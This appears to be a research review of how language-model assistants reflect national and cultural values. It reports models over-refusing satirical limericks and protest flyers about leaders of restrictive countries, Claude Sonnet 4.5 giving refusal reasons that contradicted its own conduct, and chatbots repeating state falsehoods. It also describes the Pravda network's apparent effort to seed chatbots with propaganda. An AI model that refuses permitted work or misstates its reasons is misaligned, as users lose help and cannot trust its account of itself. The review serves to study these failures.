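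The main result concerns two of the seven requests, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for permissive jurisdictions and 34% for restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The 95% confidence interval is very wide (2.8 to 27), probably because there are only ten jurisdictions. The models refused requests for a political opinion equally often for both groups (41%), and nearly always refused requests involving violence.

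The averages also hide large differences between models. The Board's text gives both rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals, permissive | Refusals, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

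Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Both are Google models, so neither the developer nor its country can fully explain the pattern.

Refusals could originate at several stages. Pretraining data may contain many statements that insulting the Thai king is a crime and few about insulting the British king. In post-training, a developer may have taught the model not to help with anything that could put people in danger, and protesting is more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile. A company may also have restricted certain topics to avoid legal or commercial trouble. The Board says it cannot determine which of these caused the refusals.

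The reasons models give are not reliable evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it would not make protest flyers about any political leader in any country, but it made all five the researchers requested about Donald Trump.

Taiwan is a useful exception. It does not punish criticism of its leaders, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. A rule about respecting local law cannot explain that. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject, whatever the request. (Some rows in the Board's table of Taiwan figures appear to have the wrong labels. The Gemini and DeepSeek figures agree with the rates in the text only if the two companies' names are exchanged.)

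A refusal does not show that a model approves of the government. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for flyers about Xi Jinping, but it said no whenever it gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to support the authorities in a restrictive jurisdiction. Of the responses that said there were no good reasons to protest against such authorities, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive jurisdictions. Many of these responses may reflect concern for the protester.

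Additional prompts would help separate the causes. A model that refuses to write a flyer praising Xi as well as one criticising him is avoiding the subject, while a model that refuses only the critical flyer favours him. Prompts about an invented country, with and without a law against insulting its president, would isolate the effect of the law. For open models, researchers can also test whether the pattern exists before post-training.

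### Rejecting false stories

Chatbots look much less vulnerable when tested on whether they repeat specific falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In mid-July 2026, researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web.

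The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a story at all. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed most often, followed by ordinary search results and then the chatbots.

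This result is compatible with the findings of Waight and colleagues. NPR tested facts that a chatbot can look up, such as who shelled a monastery, while Waight and colleagues tested how warmly chatbots describe subjects such as a president, which fact-checking can't settle. NPR also asked all its questions in English, where Waight and colleagues would expect Chinese media to have the least influence.

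In NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. In reply to typical users' questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Stock phrases from Chinese officials, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones.

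The differences between individual chatbots are much less certain. Each chatbot answered 20 such questions per language, so Meta AI's rise from 10% to 25% is three more false answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

Many of these chatbots search the web before answering, so the Mandarin gap may have little to do with pretraining. Mistral's chatbot, for instance, cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua when it wrongly confirmed that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president. A tester can check whether a falsehood comes from pretraining or from web search by asking every question twice, with search on and off. If the falsehood disappears when search is off, the problem is in the search results, and the developer can fix it without retraining the model.

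Some people may already be trying to exploit one or both routes. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at influencing chatbots. If so, this is a much clearer case of propaganda through AI than China's scripted newspapers, whose effect on models Waight and colleagues believe has so far been unintentional. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) notes that neither Waight and colleagues' paper nor the Oversight Board's shows Beijing deliberately manipulating the American companies.

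### Where the model was built and whose view it gives

In a 2025 study, *Do language models favor their home countries?*, models did not consistently favour their own countries' leaders. In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and a version of GPT-4o to rate six leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi. When rating places, it put Taiwan and Japan at the top. The French model, Mistral, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

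DeepSeek favours China more than other models do, but it does not put China first when asked in English. Its ratings of Xi and China rose when the researchers asked in Chinese. Waight and colleagues found the same effect of language in American models.

Refusals follow a different pattern. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, 100 times each. Seven of the models date from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, were tested in 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also gave some false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear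 weapons technology.

Pan and Xu then tried to separate the effect of the developer's choices from that of the training text. If the text were the main cause, a Chinese model should refuse far less in English. The models did refuse less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu also checked whether the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious in general. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between the two groups was much smaller. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. These results suggest that companies restrict their models to satisfy the government, although Pan and Xu caution that their observational comparison does not prove this.

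Cowen describes DeepSeek as American in outlook on nearly everything except Chinese politics, and much of this evidence fits his description. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese and American models gave similarly American-looking answers on sexual morality and corporal punishment. On Chinese politics, the two groups differ sharply in what they refuse to discuss. Even so, American models' answers on Chinese politics become more favourable to Beijing when the user writes in Chinese.

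The company that sells an assistant may be in a different country from the company that built the original model. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, examined Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own market, and found that some still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. A Japanese customer could therefore buy a Japanese product that gives Beijing's position on a political question and an American-looking answer about divorce. Before attributing an answer to a country, a tester needs to know who built the original model, who retrained it, which language the user wrote in and what the question was about.

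## Tracing values to human ratings, developers' rules and law

In post-training, a company decides how its assistant should behave. It pays people to rate answers, writes rules, and adapts both to the laws of the countries where it does business. Any of these could give the assistant a preference that the training text lacks, or strengthen one already there.

### How ratings become habits

To build a preference dataset, a developer has a model write two or more candidate answers to a prompt, such as a request for advice about a quarrel with one's mother, and a rater picks the best. The second model, which learns to predict these choices, is called a reward model. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula is

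P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then trains the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty, β, for drifting too far from the model it started as. If this training works perfectly, then

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 raters compare answer A, which advises setting a boundary, with answer B, which advises asking an aunt to mediate. Of the 70 raters from one country, 63 prefer A. Of the 30 from another, 24 prefer B. In total, 69 raters prefer A and 31 prefer B, so r_A − r_B is ln(69/31), or 0.80. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.2, the finished assistant gives A about 55 times as often as B. Users in both countries then get B less than 2% of the time, although 80% of the second country's raters preferred it.

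If β were 1, the assistant would give the two answers in the ratio 69 to 31, matching the raters' votes. Pooling the ratings hides the disagreement between the countries, and strong training then makes the assistant give the majority's answer almost every time.

This loss is avoidable because a reward model also takes the prompt as input. If people in the second country write in their own language or mention where they live, the model can learn to score B higher for them, as long as the dataset contains such prompts.

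### Who the raters are

Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare three open preference datasets in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). HH is Anthropic's early "helpful and harmless" collection, PRISM is an academic project, and Community Alignment is the team's own dataset, built largely at Meta.

| | HH (2022) | PRISM (2024) | Community Alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
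| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US, UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |

The 2024 PRISM dataset includes people from 75 countries and records each person's choices separately, so researchers can see who preferred what. But nearly all the comparisons were in English, and the typical rater had only six conversations. The datasets behind commercial assistants are mostly private, and their raters may be quite different from PRISM's.

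### When every candidate answer is alike

A wider range of raters helps only if they have different answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, the raters' choices don't show which kind they prefer.

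To find out how often this happens, the team ran a survey and a model test on the same 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each country's sample representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and chose among four answers. One was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer. The team had edited the other three so that two took opposite sides on a value and one was balanced. In 70% of the prompts, the value was one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

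The team scored each choice 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or survival one, and averaged each person's scores on each axis. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners of the map. The 21 open and commercial models gave free-form answers to the same prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4o scored them. In English, almost every score was in the secular, self-expressive corner. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

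Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest model score on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The 41% is therefore the share of people in the models' part of the map, and doesn't mean that the other 59% dislike the models' answers. The main analysis also excludes every occasion when someone chose Llama's default answer, though those choices are the most direct evidence of whether people like a model's default answers.

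Some of the variety among people is probably chance. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two axes, or roughly seven per axis if they were evenly divided. Someone who picked among the three edited answers at random would also average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models' scores vary less by chance because they average over all the prompts. Chance therefore probably explains part of the contrast between varied people and uniform models, but it cannot explain why the models all lean in the same direction.

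That lean limits what raters can teach a model. Developers usually generate the answers that raters compare by sampling the same model several times. In sets of four such answers, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

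To solve this, the team had one model write all four candidates together and told it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. At least one traditional answer then appeared 60% of the time, and at least one survival answer 53% of the time.

They also tested whether training on more varied candidate answers changes the assistant. Using PRISM's prompts, they built one dataset with repeated samples from Llama, one with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one with the new method. An AI judge picked whichever answer was closer to a chosen value, such as tradition, and the team trained two Llama models on its choices. Models trained on the first two datasets beat the originals on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. Models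 trained on the dataset from the new method won about 70% to 90% of the time.

The same judge labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could have scored well by learning the judge's idea of tradition, which may differ from a devout Brazilian's. The comparison between datasets is still fair, because all three used the same judge.

Community Alignment uses this method for its candidate answers. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same answers. Raters explained 44% of their choices. They came from five countries, none of them in Africa, East Asia or the Muslim world, so an Indonesian or Nigerian view could still be missing.

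These results weaken the idea that assistants sound Western mainly because the raters were Western. If the candidate responses all express similar values before anyone rates them, replacing American raters with Indonesian ones may change little.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

To find out which training stage caused a lean, a tester can compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the assistant the developer made from it.

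A base model continues text and may not answer a question, so the tester has to rephrase each item as an unfinished sentence and give it to both the base and tuned models. Base models are also worse at following the task, and confused answers can look balanced. For example, *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, a 2025 test of social bias in Japanese, found that instruction-tuned models had higher bias scores than their untuned counterparts. But small models also looked less biased than large ones, possibly because they failed to use the information in the question.

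Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, used the before-and-after test to study which countries models mention. They wrote 1,320 questions on 66 subjects and translated them into 23 more languages, making 31,680 in all. They left the place open in each question, as in "What values shape family life in region/place?", and told the model to choose one. They tested eight assistants, most of which now have successors: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, Magistral Small and Command R.

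The models mostly chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. Such countries made up 43% of the results for Command R, 78% for GPT-4o-mini, and a share in between for the other models. Among the remaining countries, Japan came first for five models, the United States came first for GPT-4o-mini and Command R, and the two tied for Gemini.

Japan's overall lead over the United States depends partly on how the study counts references. In answers to English prompts, it counts references to Japan but not to the United States, because English is the United States' own language. Going by the published counts, leaving out the English and Japanese prompts cuts Japan's lead from 39% to 18%, and each country leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages. Japan is still surprisingly prominent, but the word "obsessed" is too strong.

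For the before-and-after test, the team gave English prompts to the base and assistant versions of eight 2024 models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. They measured how evenly each version spread its references across countries using normalised entropy, where 1 means perfectly even and 0 means always the same country. The score fell from base to assistant in seven of the eight pairs, for example from 0.79 to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 70B. Only Gemma 2 9B rose, from 0.70 to 0.71. The assistants concentrated more on the United States and Japan than the base models did, even when the developer was Chinese.

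Post-training has several steps. The team could separate them in the OLMo models because the developer also releases a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

| Model | Base | After example answers | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
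| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the fall in the score came from the example answers. The later steps, which include training on preferences, raised the score slightly in three of the four models. So the example answers are a more likely cause of this kind of concentration than the ratings are.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training plays a decisive role, but it may only be amplifying preferences the models learned in pretraining. The United States was already prominent in the base models. Post-training tends to make a model give its most likely answers more often, whatever the subject. This would make it name the countries it already favoured more often, even if no example answer mentioned them. A tester could check this by comparing the base model's ranking of countries with the assistant's. The base and assistant versions also respond differently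 to prompts in general, and the test was only in English.

Choosing a country is also different from choosing values. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) comes closer to measuring default values. In the study, models rated 150 everyday scenarios for each of 90 societies, and then again with no society named. Each model's ratings with no society named were closest to the ones it gave for the United States. But when those ratings were compared with people's actual survey answers, the United States was only between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. The models' default ratings therefore resemble their own estimates of American norms more than they resemble Americans' answers.

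### What developers tell their models

Several companies write rules for how their assistants should behave and train the assistants to follow them. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the assistant should by default answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should call fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, wrong.

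That gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides which questions fall under the exception. Countries disagree about whether corporal punishment or a ban on homosexuality violates a fundamental right, and models' survey answers on these subjects are among those that differ most from Chinese respondents'.

OpenAI's examples show how it wants the assistant to discuss unfamiliar institutions. The approved answer about the jirga, an Afghan council of elders, explains that many communities trust it and mentions human rights criticisms. The answer OpenAI marks as wrong recommends replacing the jirga with modern courts.

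Personal advice is harder to make neutral. OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy. In an example about someone who wonders whether a relationship is over, the approved reply helps the user work out what changed in their feelings, while the rejected one tells them to move on. This rules out the blunt advice that Barkin's friend received, but it still treats the decision as the user's alone. An adviser who sees marriage as a bond between families might first ask what the families think. The same update added a rule supporting users' connections with other people, which tempers this focus on the individual, at least by discouraging advice that would isolate someone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe another revision in August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of the model's abilities, and mention no change on culture.

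OpenAI also has a policy on adapting ChatGPT to particular countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. OpenAI wants local versions to reflect cultural norms and values. It says localisation may change language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. These rules are hard to apply to family advice, because advising someone to consult an elder changes more than tone but has little to do with facts. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have more freedom and can instruct the models to argue for one side.

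The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar approach to politics, favouring even-handedness and discouraging unsolicited opinions on divisive issues. Claude is also meant to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to help people on their own terms. An assistant that did this well would take family duty into account when a user brought it up. But if the user doesn't mention it, the assistant still falls back on a default, and the constitution does not specify which country's norms that default should follow.

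None of this shows how the assistants behave. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its models do not fully follow it, and describes its published compliance tests as a low-resolution view because they contain few prompts for so many rules. The rules also do not come from a cross-section of users. OpenAI ran pilot studies on them with about 1,000 people, but said the results did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

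A developer could test a rule's effect by training two copies of the same model, one with the rule and one without, and comparing their advice. Outsiders can compare answers before and after a company publishes revised rules, but companies often release new models around the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the rules or the new model changed the answers.

A company can also say openly that it wants to spread political values. In a document on its programme for foreign governments, OpenAI lists the aim of building an international coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI". This is evidence that it intends to promote democracy and American technology, but it has no obvious bearing on other values, such as views on arranged marriage.

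### What governments require

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that incites subversion of the state or undermines national unity. The official values include patriotism, harmony, freedom and equality, and are broad enough to fit most advice about marriage. This may be why the law's influence is clearest in the political topics that Chinese models refuse to discuss.

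US federal measures address a different kind of bias, a company's political slant. A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order covers only government purchases, but it could also affect other customers if a company prefers to sell everyone the same model.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy that would apply to ordinary products. Under its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its system's answers against consumers' reasonable expectations may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. According to the law firm Steptoe, the developer's motive would not matter, so the policy would also cover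 steering based on a company's own political preferences. Truthful disclosure might be a defence. Another law firm, BCLP, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

The proposal depends on what counts as an accurate or expected answer. Tech Policy Press objects that the FTC treats advertising about AI's usefulness as an implied promise that its output is free of ideology. A comment from civil-society groups including the EFF (2026) points out that, in the strictest technical sense, a language model is accurate when it matches its training text. By that standard, advice that reproduced an American lean in that text would be accurate, and correcting it for Indonesian users could look like steering. A company could reply that Indonesians reasonably expect advice that suits Indonesia, but the proposal aims to protect American consumers.

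In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) observes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and contrasts them with the refusals that the Oversight Board measured. The FTC (2026) connects the policy to foreign influence in one statement by its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said that public comments would help the agency advance President Trump's goal of expanding America's "global dominance in artificial intelligence".

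Law is easier to test than most causes because it applies only within certain borders. China's measures, for example, do not apply to services that are unavailable to the public there. A tester can compare a Chinese company's domestic chatbot with the same model running on a computer abroad, and any extra refusals in the domestic version probably come from complying with the law. Restrictions that the company trained into the model would appear in both.

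### Differences between companies in one country

If nationality determined a model's values, two companies in the same country should produce similar models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from 2024 to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then showed each model its own description and asked how favourable it was. They didn't ask the models for their own opinions, so the first step resembled ordinary use. They grouped the figures by political tags, such as support for human rights or economic planning, and compared the average ratings.

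Among American models questioned in English, Google's Gemini (Exp 1114) and xAI's Grok 1.5 Beta were at opposite ends of the spectrum. Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and environmentalism, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. Among Chinese models questioned in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was more favourable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Ernie 4.0 Turbo to those associated with central planning. Qwen and Ernie also differed in whether they leaned towards the United States and Europe or towards China and Russia.

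The team picked these pairs of models for being far apart, so typical pairs will differ less. The models also graded their own text, so some of the gap may come from how leniently each one grades. All these models have successors, and Grok in particular may have changed a lot.

The evidence also does not fully support the title. Buyl and colleagues did not measure what anyone at Google or Baidu believes, and they state that they did not try to identify the causes. They suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market, while Alibaba may want to do well on international leaderboards. If so, the models would reflect their intended customers more than their creators. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), team member Tijl De Bie says that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", and that regulators should prevent AI monopolies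 rather than enforce neutrality.

For someone tracing influence, this means that one American model cannot stand for all of them, at least on politics.

### Why Chinese models might lean towards Americans

The Chinese models in Haslett and colleagues' study gave survey answers nearly as close to Americans' as the American models did, possibly because both groups learned from much the same web text. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix of languages in the training text of open models, including Qwen, by having the models generate text and counting the languages. By this estimate, English is heavily overrepresented even compared with Common Crawl, a very large public collection of web pages. A Chinese company that wants a model to be good at science and programming has good reason to use English text, and the model also learns the social attitudes in that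 text.

Chinese companies may also have trained their models on the answers of American assistants. Using a stronger model to write example answers is cheaper than hiring people, and the new model can pick up the older one's tone and values as well as its skills. This could explain the finding that concentration on a few countries grows when models learn from example answers, but the same thing would happen if the examples only strengthened a leaning the models already had. There is little direct evidence of how much such copying affects values.

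Commercial incentives could also contribute, because a company that competes for international users has a reason to make its model resemble the market leaders. If this effect is large, Qwen should lean more American than Ernie on family and sexual morality as well as on politics.

The apparent American lean could also come from Chinese text. People who write a lot online in Chinese may be more urban, educated and permissive than the average Chinese survey respondent, and a model trained on their writing would look more American even without any American text in its training data.

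Shared text is the best-supported explanation so far, because the share of English in it can be measured and the base models tended to use the United States as an example before post-training. But a model's choice of example country is weak evidence about its values, and the two causes may well work together.

An experiment could separate these possible causes. Researchers would take one Chinese base model, test its values by having it complete unfinished sentences, and then train three copies on answers to the same everyday requests. The answers would all be in Chinese, written by an American AI assistant for the first copy, a representative group of Chinese people for the second, and Americans for the third. If the base model already leaned towards American values and the copy trained on Chinese people's answers still did, pretraining would be the main cause. If only the copy trained on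 the assistant's answers moved towards American values, the cause would be something about AI assistants that ordinary Americans do not share.

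## Testing whether prompts, fine-tuning or local models remove the bias

An assistant that stops favoring American values when a user in Jakarta mentions Indonesia spreads those values less than one that favors them whatever the user types. An audit should measure the default answers, then try to correct them by naming the country in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on local answers, or switching to a model made for the region.

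The benefit of a correction depends on how often someone applies it. If G₀ is the default gap between the advice and local opinion, G₁ is the gap once the model knows the country, and p is the share of conversations in which it knows, the average gap that users meet is

(1 − p) × G₀ + p × G₁

If naming the country cuts the gap from 1.0 to 0.2, but only one conversation in ten mentions it, the average gap falls by 8%, to 0.92. An operator that names the country in the system prompt would get the 80% reduction in every conversation.

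### Naming a country

Tao and colleagues found that cultural prompting brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o closer to local values for 71–81% of countries and territories. For the rest, it had no effect or made the match worse.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, asked eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, Hofstede's 24 questions. Each model answered 50 times with no country named, and 50 times for each of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. They added up the differences between the model's scores and the country's on the six Hofstede dimensions. Seven of the eight models moved closer to the named countries overall, while Llama 3.1's total distance rose by 27%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 1,037 to 792, or 24% (the published figure of 31% divides by the final distance instead of the starting one).

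The results varied by country. Distances to Japan and China fell by 19% and 17%, but both countries started far away, and no model got close to China. Prompts naming Iran made the match slightly worse, and prompts naming France made it 14% worse. When told to be French, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France. The French prompt brought them almost as close to the United States as the American prompt did (total distances of 909 and 892). A tester should therefore also measure the distance to countries that the prompt didn't name, because some of the movement may have little to do with the named country.

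These distances can depend heavily on the answers to a few questions. A one-point change in the average answer to one question can move a Hofstede score by 40 points, and Luther and Brown found that one or two questions accounted for most of the differences on each dimension. The models prompted for France were on average 72 points closer to the United States, a difference that the answers to just two questions could produce.

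Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models and compared ways of naming the country. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B answered 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic and Jordan. The score is the distance between the model's default English answer and the country's answers, minus the distance after the new prompt. A positive score means the prompt moved the model closer to the country's answers.

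| Model | Local language only | "I am from Jordan" | "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | "How would someone from Jordan answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so even the best prompts removed only about a fifth of the gap. Telling the model where the user came from removed about 10% of the gap for Gemini, 6% for Claude and 2% for GPT-5.4, and slightly widened it for Qwen.

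These percentages understate the improvement, because the study compares a single answer with a country's spread of answers, and no single answer can match everyone when people disagree. A tester should calculate the smallest possible distance, which is the distance between the country's median answer and that spread, and measure progress towards it.

The low scores for "I am from Jordan" are also not clearly a failure. Every prompt instructed the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure, and a user being from Jordan is no obvious reason for the model to change its answer about God. Advice is different, because a good adviser considers the client's circumstances. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, stating the country changed the written advice in several cases.

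Naming the country helped most where local opinion was far from the models' default answers. Answers improved most for Jordan in three of the four models, and they also improved substantially for Egypt, India and China. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's answers moved further from local opinion in all three. The improvement for China is compatible with the problem Luther and Brown found there, because answers can improve a lot and still be far from local opinion. *The Culture Within* (2026) finds a similar pattern inside Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Of 75 countries, naming the United States changed the models' internal state the least. Country names that changed that state more also tended to improve the answers more, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

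Switching the prompt's language is a weaker remedy. It left three of the four models in the table further from local opinion, and *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* reports that it generally made no significant difference. It may help a little when the prompt also names the society. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, models understated the differences between societies, and prompts in the local language reduced that shortfall by 22% to 69%. But the added variation matched real differences better in only two of the four models.

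The best scores in the table come from asking a model for a prediction. This tests what the model knows about a country, not whether it uses that knowledge when someone asks for help. In Asia Times, Barkin gives an example of models failing to use what they know. When asked to define the Indonesian word *malu*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mentioned its social side, a sense of one's place among other people. But when the word came up in a scenario, all three treated it as private shame to manage through self-reflection.

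### Fine-tuning on local answers

Supervised fine-tuning on local people's answers changes the default answer itself, so users benefit without having to do anything.

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 214 questions and 2,012 Singapore respondents from the World Values Survey to train seven small open models. The models were trained to give the most common answer in each of 50 groups within Singapore, such as Buddhists or Malay women. On 48 new combinations of traits, such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 55 to 64, the models' average accuracy rose from 45% to 62%. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 57%.

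The test used new groups but the same questions as training, so a model could have learned the usual Singaporean answer to each question and ignored the group. On 49 of the 214 questions, all the groups had the same most common answer. Comparing the models with a program that always gives the national answer would show how much they had learned about groups, and leaving whole topics out of training would show whether they had learned anything more general. The written answers suggest that they learned little beyond the questionnaire. An AI judge compared the values in those answers with GPT-4.1's, and training raised the models' win rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average.

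Before training, the models were best at imitating Singaporeans who were young, male, Chinese or Christian. Whether training widened the disparities in the size of the errors, as Tan and colleagues warn, depends on the measure. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the difference between the largest and smallest average error shrank from 0.081 to 0.070. It grew only as a share of the largest error, because errors fell for everyone.

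Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested models on only one question, which they held back. It asked how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10. They wrote 63 personas, each with a country, sex, age group and level of education, and asked each model the question 100 times per persona. The personas came from China, the United States and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because Poland was not in that wave of the survey.

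They then fine-tuned two models, each on the five personas it had matched worst, using those groups' answers to 200 or more non-religious questions. All five personas were American for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model. The table shows the average change in Wasserstein distance on the question about God, where a negative number means a better match.

| Personas | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
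|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | −0.058 | +0.082 |
| Other Americans | +0.008 | −0.047 (all Americans) |
| Other Chinese | +0.077 (all Chinese) | +0.085 |
| Slovaks | −0.032 | −0.001 |

Bielik moved closer to people's answers on all five of its targets, with the average distance falling from 0.342 to 0.284. But its match with other American personas did not improve on average, and its match with Chinese personas got about 50% worse. Averaged over all 63 personas, Bielik moved about 0.013 further from people's answers. Qwen got worse on four of its five targets and barely changed on the fifth.

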